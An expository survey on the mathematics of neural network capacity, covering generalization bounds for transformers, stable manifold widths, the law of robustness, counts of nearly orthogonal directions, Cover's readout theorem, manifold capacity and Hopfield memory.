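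Baxter regarded the required number of tasks as a worst case and thought fewer would probably be enough in practice. In an experiment with a ten-pixel "retina", a small network learned functions that depended only on how many adjacent pixels were lit, from one to four. The number of examples needed per function fell as the number of functions grew, as predicted. But an encoder trained on only one function worked well for all 14 functions in the environment, because it had learned to ignore the position of the lit pixels. This was a very easy case, with only 40 possible inputs. The theory also assumes that all the tasks are available together, which is not true in continual learning.

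### Covering bounds for transformers

Most language models are transformers, in which each token's vector is updated using a weighted average of information from other tokens, a mechanism called attention. *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) bounds the covering number of a class of small transformers by rounding their parameters. The natural logarithm of the covering number is at most the number of parameters times

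ln(1,224,256·P⁴·D²²·M²⁶/ε),

where P is the number of tokens, D the width and M the largest allowed size of a parameter. With 16 tokens, width 20, M = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 96 per parameter, or 138 bits. Substituting it into the single-resolution bound shows that reducing the sampling term to 0.1 takes about 4,800 examples per parameter.

Other researchers limit the sizes of the weight matrices instead of counting parameters. With suitable limits, *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) obtains bounds that do not depend on the length of the input. Bounds of this kind often contain a factor C^L for a network of L layers, because an error in one layer can grow by a factor of C in each later layer. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, reduce this factor by splitting each weight matrix into two parts. The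 first contains the few directions in which the matrix acts strongly, and they cover it as a low-rank matrix. The second contains the many weak directions, which need only a coarse covering. They then combine the coverings layer by layer and apply a version of Dudley's integral. One can choose a different split for each matrix after training.

For a model with L layers of width W, matrices of rank r and n training examples, Sakai and Imaizumi's bound is of order √(rLW/n), while earlier bounds are of order C^L·L^(3/2)·√(rW/n) in the worst case. With 12 layers, width 768 and rank 64, these are 768/√n and 9,216·C^12/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound falls below 1 at about 590,000 examples, and the older one at 85 million if C = 1 or about 1.4 × 10^15 if C = 2. Sakai and Imaizumi still expect their bounds to be vacuous in practice (larger than the largest possible error) because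 the omitted constants may be large. Their model also leaves out standard components such as residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, ask how many examples a transformer needs before it learns to recall. Each example pairs a mixture of documents with a query that matches one of them, and the model has to predict a number that depends on the matching document. Each document is a smooth probability distribution over token contents, described by a list of coefficients whose typical size falls roughly as exp(−j^a), where j is the coefficient's position in the list.

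The transformer uses attention to pick out the matching document and then estimates its first D coefficients. Keeping more coefficients reduces the error from the ones left out, but predicting from D numbers is a D-dimensional learning problem, with an error of about n^(−1/D). The best D is of order (ln n)^(1/(a+1)), and the resulting error is

exp(−c·(ln n)^(a/(a+1))).

Kawata and Suzuki use packing numbers to prove that no method can improve on this except in the constant c, although their lower bound relies on slightly different assumptions about the documents. With a = 1 and c = 1, the error is 0.024 after a million examples and still 0.005 after a trillion. The result limits how fast a model can learn the skill of recall, but not how many documents it can hold, and it assumes that each mixture contains few documents.

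### Why the bounds are usually too loose

The class of ten-layer networks of width 100 described earlier has a metric entropy of up to 7.9 million bits at ε = 0.01. With 60,000 training examples, the sampling term is 6.8, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 270 million examples, but networks of this size can learn useful classifiers from far fewer.

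Better coverings alone cannot fix this. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that standard image classifiers could fit random labels perfectly. A class that can match any labels on the sample has close to the maximum Rademacher complexity. If it can do the same on a much larger set of images, it also contains functions that are right on every training image and wrong on nearly all the others. A guarantee for the whole class has to hold for those functions, even if training never finds them.

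Leroux and colleagues conclude, citing a 2019 paper by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter, that in deep learning every bound over a set fixed before seeing the data must be vacuous. As a general statement this is too strong, since a fixed set can be small enough to exclude the networks that memorise. Nakhleh and Nowak consider ReLU networks in which the absolute values of the weights into each unit after the first layer add up to at most 1. With d inputs and L layers, the Rademacher complexity is at most

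2c·√((L ln 2 + ln(d + 1))/n),

where c depends on the first layer and the range of inputs. For ten layers, 784 inputs and 60,000 examples this is 0.03c, whatever the width. The price is a much smaller class. Such networks can't oscillate rapidly along any direction, so the class excludes the network with 524,288 peaks described earlier.

Trained networks often have weights too large for norms to give a useful guarantee. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) reports that norm-based bounds are generally vacuous, that some cannot be computed, and that some rise when generalisation improves. Margins help somewhat, where a classifier's margin on an example is the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the next best. If the margin is γ, changing every score by less than γ/2 leaves the answer the same, so a covering at about that resolution is enough. Norm-based metric entropies at resolution ε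 often grow as 1/ε², in which case doubling the margin cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter.

A more direct reply is to cover only the weights that training visits. A run of a million steps visits at most a million settings, so the logarithm of the covering number is at most 13.8, however many parameters the network has. In one bound that Leroux and colleagues describe, this makes the covering term 0.04 for 60,000 examples. But the visited weights depend on the data, so the bound needs another term that measures how strongly. Without that term, one could train a network to memorise the sample, cover it with a single point, and wrongly conclude that it generalises. Leroux and colleagues describe the term as essentially intractable for the optimisers people use. Newer bounds replace it with an assumption that changing a few examples alters the visited set only slightly, so the guarantee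 requires showing that training is stable in this sense.

Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, show that the step size of gradient descent limits a weighted norm of the network, because it limits how sharply the loss can curve at a solution where training remains stable. They study two-layer networks whose units each see a small patch of the input, with inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The gap between training and true error falls at a rate close to n^(−1/6), while the corresponding guarantees for fully connected networks become vacuous. The advantage depends on the patches, and for some datasets a network can satisfy the same stability condition and still memorise every example.

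Non-vacuous bounds exist for large models, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that earlier ones usually cover randomised, compressed or quantised versions of a network, so they need not hold for the model people use. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the active features in a model's representations instead of its parameters. With 200,000 tokens of calibration text, its bound on the loss of the smallest GPT-2 model is 14.84 bits per token, just below the 15.62 bits of uniform random guessing. With 32,000 tokens, the bound is 20.11 bits, which is vacuous.

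## How the demand for stability limits a fixed number of parameters

A model can have enough bits and enough training data and still fail because the representation it needs is too fragile to find or to store. The three-parameter formula for continuous functions is an extreme case. In the example with 100 angles, its parameter θ₂ needed about 200 digits. Changing θ₂ by 1 turns the angles by up to a radian and produces a different function, and double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so rounding could change θ₂ by roughly 10^183. Two nearly identical targets can also need very different values of θ₂, which gives little guidance to a search by small steps.

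Approximation theorists call a method stable if small errors in its input and its parameters have small effects on its output. A method that is stable in this sense may still lose everything it has learned when training continues.

### Stable manifold widths

Cohen, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation*, represent an approximation method as two maps. The encoder *a* assigns *n* real parameters to each function *f* in a class *K*, and the decoder *M* turns the parameters back into a function. For a neural network with a fixed architecture, *M* is the network and *a* is the procedure that chooses the weights. The encoder may receive a noisy version of *f*, and the computer may store the parameters inexactly. If both maps are Lipschitz with constant γ, an error of η in the function and a further error of η′ in the parameters change the output by at most γ²η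 + γη′.

The stable manifold width is the smallest worst-case error that such a pair of maps can achieve:

δ*(n, γ) = inf over a and M of sup over f in K of ‖f − M(a(f))‖, with a and M both γ-Lipschitz.

We can measure distances between parameter vectors in any norm, as long as we use the same one for both maps. The parameters can have unlimited precision, so any limit on what they can hold must come from the Lipschitz conditions.

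Restricting only the decoder would not be enough. If we fix θ₁ = 1 and hold θ₃ constant in the three-parameter formula, changing θ₂ by η changes the output by at most η, so the decoder is 1-Lipschitz. All the instability is in the encoder, which maps similar functions to values of θ₂ scattered over a range of about 10^200. Dividing θ₂ by 10^200 would keep it between 0 and 1, but would raise the decoder's Lipschitz constant to 10^200. Cohen and colleagues note that rescaling the parameters changes the two maps' Lipschitz constants but not their product.

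### Entropy numbers as a speed limit

The first main result of Cohen and colleagues is that stable manifold widths cannot shrink at a faster polynomial rate than the entropy numbers. Let ε_n be the entropy number of K for n bits. For every r > 0,

ε_n ≤ C·(n + 1)^(−r) · sup over m of (m + 1)^r δ*(m, γ),

where C depends only on r and γ. If the stable widths fall as n^(−r), the entropy numbers must fall at least as fast. Bernd Carl proved the first inequality of this type in 1981, for approximation by linear spaces.

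The inequality compares whole sequences, and the same comparison can fail at a single n. For the unit ball in m dimensions, m parameters reproduce every vector exactly, so the stable width is zero, but the entropy number is positive for any finite number of bits.

DeVore and colleagues give a short proof of a slightly weaker version. Suppose that n parameters achieve an error of at most ε/3 on K and that the encoder's outputs all lie in the unit ball. Take a largest set of functions in K that are pairwise more than ε apart. Encoding and decoding moves each by at most ε/3, so the decoded functions are still more than ε/3 apart. The decoder stretches distances by at most γ, so the parameter vectors must be more than ε/(3γ) apart. By the volume argument, the unit ball has room for at most (1 + 6γ/ε)^n such vectors. Therefore

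log₂ N(ε) ≤ n · log₂(1 + 6γ/ε).

Each parameter can contribute at most log₂(1 + 6γ/ε) bits, however many digits it has. For the Lipschitz functions on [0,1] that start at zero, with γ = 1, an error of 0.001 corresponds to ε = 0.003, where the metric entropy is at least 332 bits. Each parameter contributes at most about 11 bits, so a stable method needs at least 31 parameters to reach that error.

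The logarithm appears because this proof allows the parameter vectors to lie anywhere in the unit ball. Cohen and colleagues remove it by refining the covering one scale at a time. With the m parameters needed for an error of δ/8, the Lipschitz encoder maps the part of K inside a ball of radius δ to vectors within γδ of the vector for the ball's centre. Functions at least δ/2 apart must have vectors at least δ/(4γ) apart. The ratio of these two lengths doesn't depend on δ, so at most (1 + 16γ²)^m balls of radius δ/2 cover this part of K. For γ = 2, this is about six bits per parameter each time the radius is halved. If the error falls polynomially in the number of parameters, m grows geometrically with each halving, so the last few halvings account for most of the total bits.

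The shorter proof uses only the boundedness of the encoder's outputs, not its Lipschitz condition. Petrova and Wojtaszczyk study Lipschitz widths, which drop that condition and measure the smallest error a Lipschitz decoder can achieve with parameters from a unit ball. A Lipschitz width is at most the corresponding stable manifold width if the decoder's Lipschitz constant may be as large as γ² times the diameter of K.

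### What continuity alone rules out

If the decoder is only continuous, nearly equal parameters can produce very distant functions, and the proof fails. Cohen and colleagues give an example in a space with infinitely many coordinates. The set K contains the origin and one point on each axis, with the j-th point at distance α_j = 1/(1 + log₂ j) from the origin.

Continuous maps with a single parameter can approximate this set to any accuracy. The encoder maps the j-th point to α_j, and the decoder follows a path of straight segments through the first k points. It reproduces those points exactly and returns the k-th point for all later ones, with an error below 1.42·α_k, which tends to zero as k grows. Yet the entropy numbers fall only as 1/n, because the distances between points shrink slowly. The parameters for the 1,023rd and 1,024th points differ by about 0.00001, while the points are 0.13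 apart. The decoder therefore has to stretch distances by a factor of about 11,000, and this factor grows without bound as k increases.

For the usual smoothness classes, continuity alone severely restricts what a fixed number of parameters can achieve. DeVore and colleagues report that continuous maps with n parameters cannot achieve an error below order n^(−s/d) for functions of d variables with s derivatives.

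The Lipschitz functions on [0,1] show why. Divide the interval into n + 1 equal pieces and put a triangular bump of height 1/(2(n + 1)) on each. Multiply each bump by a coefficient between −1 and 1, with at least one coefficient equal to 1 or −1. The resulting functions form a surface that is topologically an n-dimensional sphere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous encoder with n parameters gives the same parameters to some function f on this surface and to its opposite, −f. The decoder returns the same output for both, so its error on one of them is at least 1/(2(n + 1)). An error of 0.001 therefore requires at least 499 parameters, compared with the 31 from the entropy argument.

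Deep ReLU networks double the exponent on the same class, giving an error of order n^(−2). The rule that chooses their weights must therefore be discontinuous, so a training procedure whose final weights depend continuously on the target could not match that rate on the whole class.

### A converse in Hilbert space

The second main result goes in the other direction. In a Hilbert space, where distances behave as in Euclidean geometry, every compact set K satisfies

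δ*(26n, 2) ≤ 3ε_n.

If 1,000 bits can describe every function in a class with a root-mean-square error of 0.01, then 26,000 stable parameters can describe them with an error of 0.03. Together with the first result, this means stable widths and entropy numbers have the same polynomial rate. Stability therefore raises the requirements already set by the number of bits by at most a constant factor.

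The proof starts with the 2^n centres of a best covering. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a linear map can send these centres into 26n dimensions without increasing any distance between them or reducing any by more than half. This map is the encoder on the centres. The decoder sends each image back to its centre, so it at most doubles distances. Kirszbraun's theorem then extends both maps to their whole spaces without increasing their Lipschitz constants.

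Any f in K lies within ε_n of some centre. The encoder doesn't increase that distance and the decoder at most doubles it, so the output is within 2ε_n of the same centre and within 3ε_n of f.

DeVore and colleagues point out that the construction is not practical. It begins with 2^n centres, far too many to compute with even when n = 1,000, and it gives no way of finding the encoder from data. The result is also weaker outside Hilbert space. When the distance is the largest vertical gap between two graphs, Cohen and colleagues prove the result only with Lipschitz constants of order n^(3/4) and an extra factor of order n^(3/2) in the error. They leave open how fast stable widths fall for many standard smoothness classes when the error isn't a root mean square.

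The extension step is useful in compressed sensing, which aims to recover a long vector with few large entries from a small number of measurements. Suppose we want the Euclidean error to be within a constant factor of the error from keeping only the k largest entries of a vector of length N. Linear measurements can guarantee this only if their number is proportional to N. Cohen and colleagues show that nonlinear Lipschitz measurements need only about a constant times k·log(N/k). For N = 1,000,000 and k = 100, k·log(N/k) is about 900.

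### The law of robustness

Stable widths concern errors in the target function and the parameters, but a trained network can also be sensitive to changes in its inputs. For example, a small change in an image can change the network's answer. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, show that a network that fits noisy data needs many parameters to avoid this sensitivity.

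Let n now be the number of training examples, d the number of input coordinates and p the number of parameters. The labels contain noise of variance σ², so even the true underlying function has a mean squared error of about σ² on the training data. If a model's training error is lower than σ² by τ, it has fitted some of the noise. With high probability, the Lipschitz constant of every such model, as a function of its input, is at least of order

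(τ/σ) · √(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. Keeping it near 1 takes about nd parameters, although n parameters are generally enough to fit n labels.

The proof begins with a single function chosen before seeing the data. In high dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs. If the inputs are evenly spread over a sphere of radius 1, for example, an L-Lipschitz function f satisfies

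P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. A distribution with this property satisfies isoperimetry. Suppose that the labels are random, half of them 1 and half −1, and that f must match them all. The average of f is at least 1 away from one of these two values. At a random input, f therefore takes that value with probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)), and it has to do so at n/2 independent inputs. The probability of a perfect fit is at most about exp(−nd/L²), if we ignore the constants in the exponent.

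For a class of N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times the bound for a single function. A fit is therefore unlikely unless ln N is at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/ln N). An infinite class needs an ε-net, as in the learning bounds. If the parameters lie in a region of diameter W, and moving them by a small distance changes the function by at most J times that distance, a net of (1 + 60WJ/τ)^p functions is fine enough. The logarithm of this size is p times a logarithmic factor, and substituting it for ln N gives the law.

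For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke use the fact that a model's training error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise in the labels. Isoperimetry makes such a correlation unlikely for any one smooth function, and the rest of the argument is the same.

### An example the size of MNIST

MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. The images probably vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest that an effective dimension may be more appropriate. The table omits constants and logarithms.

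| Parameters p | √(nd/p) for d = 784 | √(nd/p) for d = 15 | √(n/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 200,000 | 15 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 3 million | 4.0 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.036 |

The omitted factors greatly change the number of parameters required. For 60,000 random labels, with d = 784, c = 1 and L = 1, the probability bound above means that the class must contain at least about 2^(16.9 million) functions before a perfect fit becomes likely. With 16 bits per parameter, that takes about 1.06 million parameters rather than 47 million. For L = 5, about 41,000 parameters are enough to meet the bound.

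Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on MNIST by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who trained networks to resist small changes to the pixels. Accuracy on altered test images jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts one to ten million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, since the experiments measured test accuracy rather than a Lipschitz constant, and limited how much each pixel could change rather than the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. The choice of effective dimension could also make the prediction ten times too high or too low.

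The law is nearly tight, because a model with n(d + 1) parameters can fit all the labels with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. The model stores every training input and label and places a smooth bump of the right height at each input. But on a typical new input, far from all the stored ones, it outputs zero, so its small Lipschitz constant does not make its predictions good.

### Assumptions and weaker versions

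The theorem requires label noise, because without it the class could contain a smooth function that fits perfectly. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of distributions that do. The parameters must not be too large, since one enormous parameter could be used to select any function from a list. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter, which can be as large as 2^(2^d). For n up to 2^d/100, this network fits at least three quarters of n random labels with a Lipschitz constant of at most order d^(3/2).

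In a deep network, J can grow exponentially with the number of layers D, which weakens the bound to √(nd/(Dp)). The dependence on depth nearly disappears if the layers' combined stretching factor is only polynomially large. The law still applies to a small network trained to copy the behaviour of a large robust one.

The Lipschitz constant is also a worst case over all inputs. A model can fit the labels with an exponentially small average squared slope, so the law doesn't imply that a typical input is fragile.

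Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the isoperimetry condition and require only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. An L-Lipschitz function on a region of diameter 2 can vary by up to 2L, whatever the dimension, so the factor d disappears from the exponent and the bound becomes τ√(n/p). They cite an earlier construction showing that this rate is the best possible in general. For arbitrary data, the theory therefore requires only about n parameters, and the larger figure, nd, depends on the inputs being spread out in many directions.

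Wu and colleagues also prove a bound of order τ·n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. The proof uses the covering number of all Lipschitz functions and Dudley's integral. As n grows, the inputs get closer together, and fitting noisy labels at neighbouring inputs requires steeper slopes. With n = 60,000 and d = 15, n^(1/d) is about 2.1, but the constants in the theorem reduce the bound to roughly 0.0025τ. Wu and colleagues conclude that large datasets can hurt robustness and suggest that using less data may sometimes help. That advice applies only to models that fit the noise. If training stops at the noise level, neither bound applies.

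### Robustness on new data

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalisation, which means keeping the error low on new inputs after small adversarial changes. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study the robust error, the average of the worst squared error within distance ρ of each input. For an L-Lipschitz model whose ordinary training error is σ² − τ, the robust error on new data exceeds the robust training error by at least

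σ² − (√(σ² − τ) + Lρ)².

With σ = 0.5, τ = 0.09, L = 2 and ρ = 0.02, the robust training error is at most 0.194, and the robust error on new data is at least 0.25. A model can therefore fit noise smoothly enough that its robust error is lower on the training set than on new data.

For the class of all L-Lipschitz functions, More and colleagues find that L must still be of order n^(1/d). For functions with a small robust loss, their lower bound on L also depends on ρ and on √(r/n), where r limits the mean of the squared loss. The evidence is weak for their interpretation that the law changes at the local scale. The bound still depends on ρ when r = 16, which admits every function in the class, so the restriction to small losses cannot cause that dependence. In the numerical example, the new bound never exceeds 5, however large n becomes. The bound does not depend directly on p, and the paper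 reports no experiments.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extend the law to classifiers, whose outputs jump from one label to another. The Lipschitz constant of a classifier's underlying scores is a poor measure of its robustness, because multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies the constant by 1,000 without changing any decision. They use class stability instead, the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted label. For a finite class of classifiers, let p be the natural logarithm of its size. In high dimensions, a classifier that fits the training data better than any member of the class can do on new data has class stability of order at most √(p/(nd)). With p close to n, this is 1/√d, or about 0.036 for 784 dimensions, and a stability near 1 again takes p of order nd.

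Isoperimetry alone limits any classifier that uses two labels about equally often to a stability of order 1/√d, because nearly every point of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any set that fills half of it. More parameters can raise stability well above that level only if the classifier gives nearly every input the same label or the data form separate clusters. Von Berg and colleagues state that their framework extends to mixtures of such clusters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, wider networks were more stable, and stability rose with test accuracy. Measures based on the size of the weights were largely uninformative.

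### Perturbation and retention

Training on a new task can move the parameters a long way, and none of these results limits how far. If the decoder is γ-Lipschitz and training moves the parameters by a distance Δ, the function changes by at most γΔ, which may be large enough to erase an earlier task. In the definition of the stable manifold width, the encoder receives the whole target function at once, and the law of robustness assumes that all n examples are available together, so neither covers tasks that arrive in sequence.

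A model with one parameter can be stable and still forget what it learned. Let f(x) = wx, with x and w both between −1 and 1. The maps from f to w and from w to f are both 1-Lipschitz, and the one parameter represents every function in the class exactly. If we train the model on y = x and then on y = −x, w moves from 1 to −1, and the output at x = 1 is wrong by 2 on the first task. The three-parameter formula is extremely unstable, but it computes the same function indefinitely if we store its parameters' digits exactly and never update them.

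## How much a representation of fixed width can hold apart

Even a network with frozen parameters must represent everything at a given layer in a fixed number of coordinates, d. How much fits into them depends on how the representation is used. A space with d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, can hold tens of millions of nearly perpendicular directions. But a linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and checks its sign, can give arbitrary labels to only about 1,536 points, and a recurrent network of 768 units with the classic learning rule can keep only about 100 arbitrary patterns as stable states.

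### Nearly orthogonal directions

The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. In d dimensions, at most d unit vectors can have pairwise inner products of exactly zero. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, asks how many fit if the inner products only have to lie between −t and t. The exact answer depends on open sphere-packing problems, but random vectors give a simple lower bound.

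Let y be a fixed unit vector in d dimensions, and consider the cap of unit vectors whose inner product with y is at least t. If t is at most about 0.7, the cone joining this cap to the origin fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − t²). The cone therefore fills at most (1 − t²)^(d/2) of the unit ball, which is less than e^(−dt²/2), and the cap covers the same fraction of the sphere. The opposite cap is the same size, so the inner product of y with a random unit vector falls outside the tolerance ±t with probability at most 2e^(−dt²/2).

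A random draw of n unit vectors contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs outside the tolerance is less than n²·e^(−dt²/2). When n = e^(dt²/4), the expected number is less than 1, so at least one possible draw contains no such pair. For d = 768 and t = 0.3, n is about 3.2 × 10^7. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) uses a similar argument to show that the number of nearly orthogonal vectors grows exponentially with dimension.

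Choosing the vectors one at a time does much better. Each choice rules out at most 2e^(−dt²/2) of the sphere, so we can continue until we have at least ½e^(dt²/2) vectors. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) cites a bound of the same order by Kainen and Kůrková. For d = 768 the two methods guarantee:

| Largest inner product allowed | Random draw | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 23 |
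| 0.2 | 2,164 | 2.3 million |
| 0.3 | 32 million | 5.1 × 10^14 |

The first row is useless, since the 768 coordinate axes are already exactly orthogonal. We can double that number by adding 768 mutually orthogonal vectors whose entries are all ±1/√768, because each has an inner product of magnitude 0.036 with every axis. At width 4,096, the random-draw bound guarantees 28,000 vectors even for t = 0.1. The exponent is proportional to dt², so a claim that a representation has room for exponentially many directions means little without a value for the tolerance t.

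Requiring vectors to be nearly orthogonal is much stricter than requiring them to be distinguishable. Unit vectors with inner products below 0.3 are at least 1.18 apart. If points only have to be more than 0.5 apart, the volume bound guarantees at least 2^768 of them in the 768-dimensional unit ball. But a network can add several nearly orthogonal vectors together and still read each one.

A representation of fixed width can add together only a limited number of features before they interfere too much. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, considers a vector h = au + bv, where u and v are unit vectors that stand for two features. The inner product of h with u is a + b(u·v), where b(u·v) is cross-talk from the other feature. If k features are active at similar strengths and their directions behave like random ones in d dimensions, the cross-talk is typically about √(k/d) of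 the signal. With d = 768, that is 0.11 for ten features and 0.3 for 69. In the worst case, the errors all have the same sign, and four features that each overlap the target by 0.3 produce cross-talk 1.2 times as large as the signal.

Even in the typical case, a large dictionary leads to false reports. Suppose ten of the 32 million features are active at strength 1, and a readout reports every feature whose inner product with h exceeds 0.5. Cross-talk pushes about one absent feature in 190,000 over the threshold, which produces about 170 false reports. A decoder that considers all the features jointly, as in compressed sensing, can do better but needs more computation.

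Trained models don't necessarily spread their vectors out this way. Luisto measured the cosine between every pair of input vectors in several language models. In the smallest GPT-2, which has one input vector per token, the average cosine was 0.27, and a quarter of the pairs were above 0.30. Cosines between random vectors of this width would average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.036. An average of 0.27 would result if all the vectors shared a component about half their length, which would not help to tell tokens apart. The average was 0.02 in RoBERTa and 0.53 in DistilBERT, which have the same width as this GPT-2. Luisto points out that training does not aim for small overlaps, since related tokens should have similar vectors.

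### Cover's count of linear readouts

Giving points arbitrary labels is harder than telling them apart. There are 2^p ways to label p points with + or −. A linear readout achieves a labelling if some hyperplane through the origin has all the + points on one side and all the − points on the other. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the labellings that a readout can achieve when the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent:

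C(p, d) = 2 · Σ_i binom(p − 1, i), with i running from 0 to d − 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first p points that some hyperplane achieves. If one such hyperplane passes through the new point, tilting it slightly puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p, d − 1) labellings extend in two ways. Therefore

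C(p + 1, d) = C(p, d) + C(p, d − 1),

and the formula follows because a single point has two labellings.

The fraction of labellings that a readout can achieve, C(p, d)/2^p, equals the probability that p − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads. This fraction is 1 for up to d points and exactly one half for 2d points. With d = 768, a readout can achieve 99.99% of the labellings of 1,400 points, but about 0.003% of the labellings of 1,700 points. Because the drop is sharp in high dimensions, physicists describe the capacity of a linear readout as two points per dimension.

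The 32 million nearly orthogonal vectors can be given binary labels in 2^32,000,000 ways, and a linear readout can produce at most about 2^12,900 of them. A readout can still separate any one or two of the vectors from the rest. To separate a pair, it can use their sum as its weight vector. The sum has an inner product of at least 0.7 with each of the two and at most 0.6 with any other vector, so a threshold of 0.65 works.

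Cover's count allows points to lie arbitrarily close to the hyperplane, where even slight noise could change their labels. Elizabeth Gardner's 1988 theory adds a margin, a minimum distance between each point and the hyperplane. For random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, a margin of 0.036 reduces the capacity from 1,536 points to about 400.

Labels can also be real numbers, such as the position of an object. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) derives the capacity for this case. If the readout must match the labels exactly, the capacity is one point per dimension, since a linear readout can fit any d values at d linearly independent points. For random points and labels, the paper's formula gives 1.17 points per dimension if errors may be up to half the standard deviation of the labels. Allowing errors of up to a full standard deviation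 raises this only to 1.85, and makes the readout nearly worthless.

### From points to object manifolds

A network usually gives an object more than one vector, because the activations change with pose, lighting or context. Neuroscientists call the set of all responses to one object its manifold (*Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information*, 2024). Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky extended the readout's capacity from points to manifolds, giving all points of a manifold the same label. The manifold capacity is the largest ratio P/d at which a hyperplane can usually separate P randomly labelled manifolds. *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (2023) describes the same sharp transition for manifolds as for points.

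Tiny manifolds behave like points, so their capacity is 2. At the other extreme, suppose each manifold extends indefinitely in D directions. The weights of the readout must be orthogonal to all of these, or some points would end up on the wrong side. This uses up PD of the d dimensions and leaves d − PD for separating the P centres. Setting P = 2(d − PD) gives

P/d = 2/(2D + 1).

With D = 10 and d = 768, a readout can label only about 73 such objects, compared with 1,536 points. For manifolds of finite size, the number is between these two.

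For real data, the number of manifolds is fixed, so researchers vary the dimension instead. They project the activations onto random subspaces and look for the smallest dimension in which a readout succeeds at least half the time. The capacity is the number of manifolds divided by this critical dimension, as *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) explains. Slatton and colleagues applied their version to recordings from macaque monkeys viewing objects on varied backgrounds. They divided the range of an object's size or position into five intervals, with 15 images in each. Capacity rose from raw pixels to visual area V4, and again from V4 to IT, a later processing stage. A neuron that reads from IT therefore needs fewer inputs to recover the same variable with the same accuracy.

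In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) measured how capacity changes while a language model reasons. They gave 256 nested true-or-false expressions to Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, each with 31 operations to evaluate in a fixed order. The model wrote out its work and got every step right in 98% of cases. For each operation, Chun and colleagues sorted the activations into two manifolds by whether the correct result was true or false, then calculated the critical dimension at successive points in the text.

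An operation's capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote its result, then fell nearly to the level expected by chance. It rose again, but less, when a later operation needed the result. This second rise also appeared when the prompt stopped the model from restating earlier results. Ordinary linear classifiers trained on the same activations could still recover the result with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations. The same pattern appeared in two other models, and in a task where the model decided from a written description whether a person met a set of criteria.

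Cover's theorem shows why the two measures can disagree. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a hyperplane can separate 256 points in general position however they are labelled, so a classifier can succeed by using directions that barely stand out. The critical dimension is low only if the two groups are still separable after most of the information is removed. For 256 unstructured points, the critical dimension would be about 128.

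The capacity measurements support Chun and colleagues' conclusion that the model clears away old results, but not their explanation that it does so to save room. 31 orthogonal directions are enough to keep 31 true-or-false values separable, and the activations have far more coordinates than that. The model may instead stop amplifying a result when the result has no immediate use.

### Patterns as stable states

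Besides classifying the vectors it receives, as a readout does, a memory has to restore them when they are damaged. In a recurrent network, each unit repeatedly updates its activity from a weighted sum of the other units' activities. An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which all nearby states return. If a stored pattern is an attractor, the network can recover it from a partial or noisy copy.

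The standard model is the Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982. It has N units with values 1 or −1. The Hebbian rule sets the weight between two units to the sum, over all stored patterns, of the product of their values, divided by N. When the network is in one of its p stored patterns, each unit receives its correct value plus cross-talk from the other patterns. The cross-talk has a standard deviation of about √(p/N), the same formula as for overlapping features. At p = 0.14N the standard deviation is 0.37, and about 0.4% of the units flip at the first update. With many more patterns, the errors reinforce each other and the network loses all its memories.

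Better weights raise the capacity from 0.14N to 2N patterns. To keep the patterns stable, each unit must compute its own value in every pattern from the other N − 1 units. Each unit does this with a linear readout that has its own incoming weights, so Cover's threshold applies to each unit separately. The network then stores 2N patterns of N bits in about N² weights, or two bits per weight.

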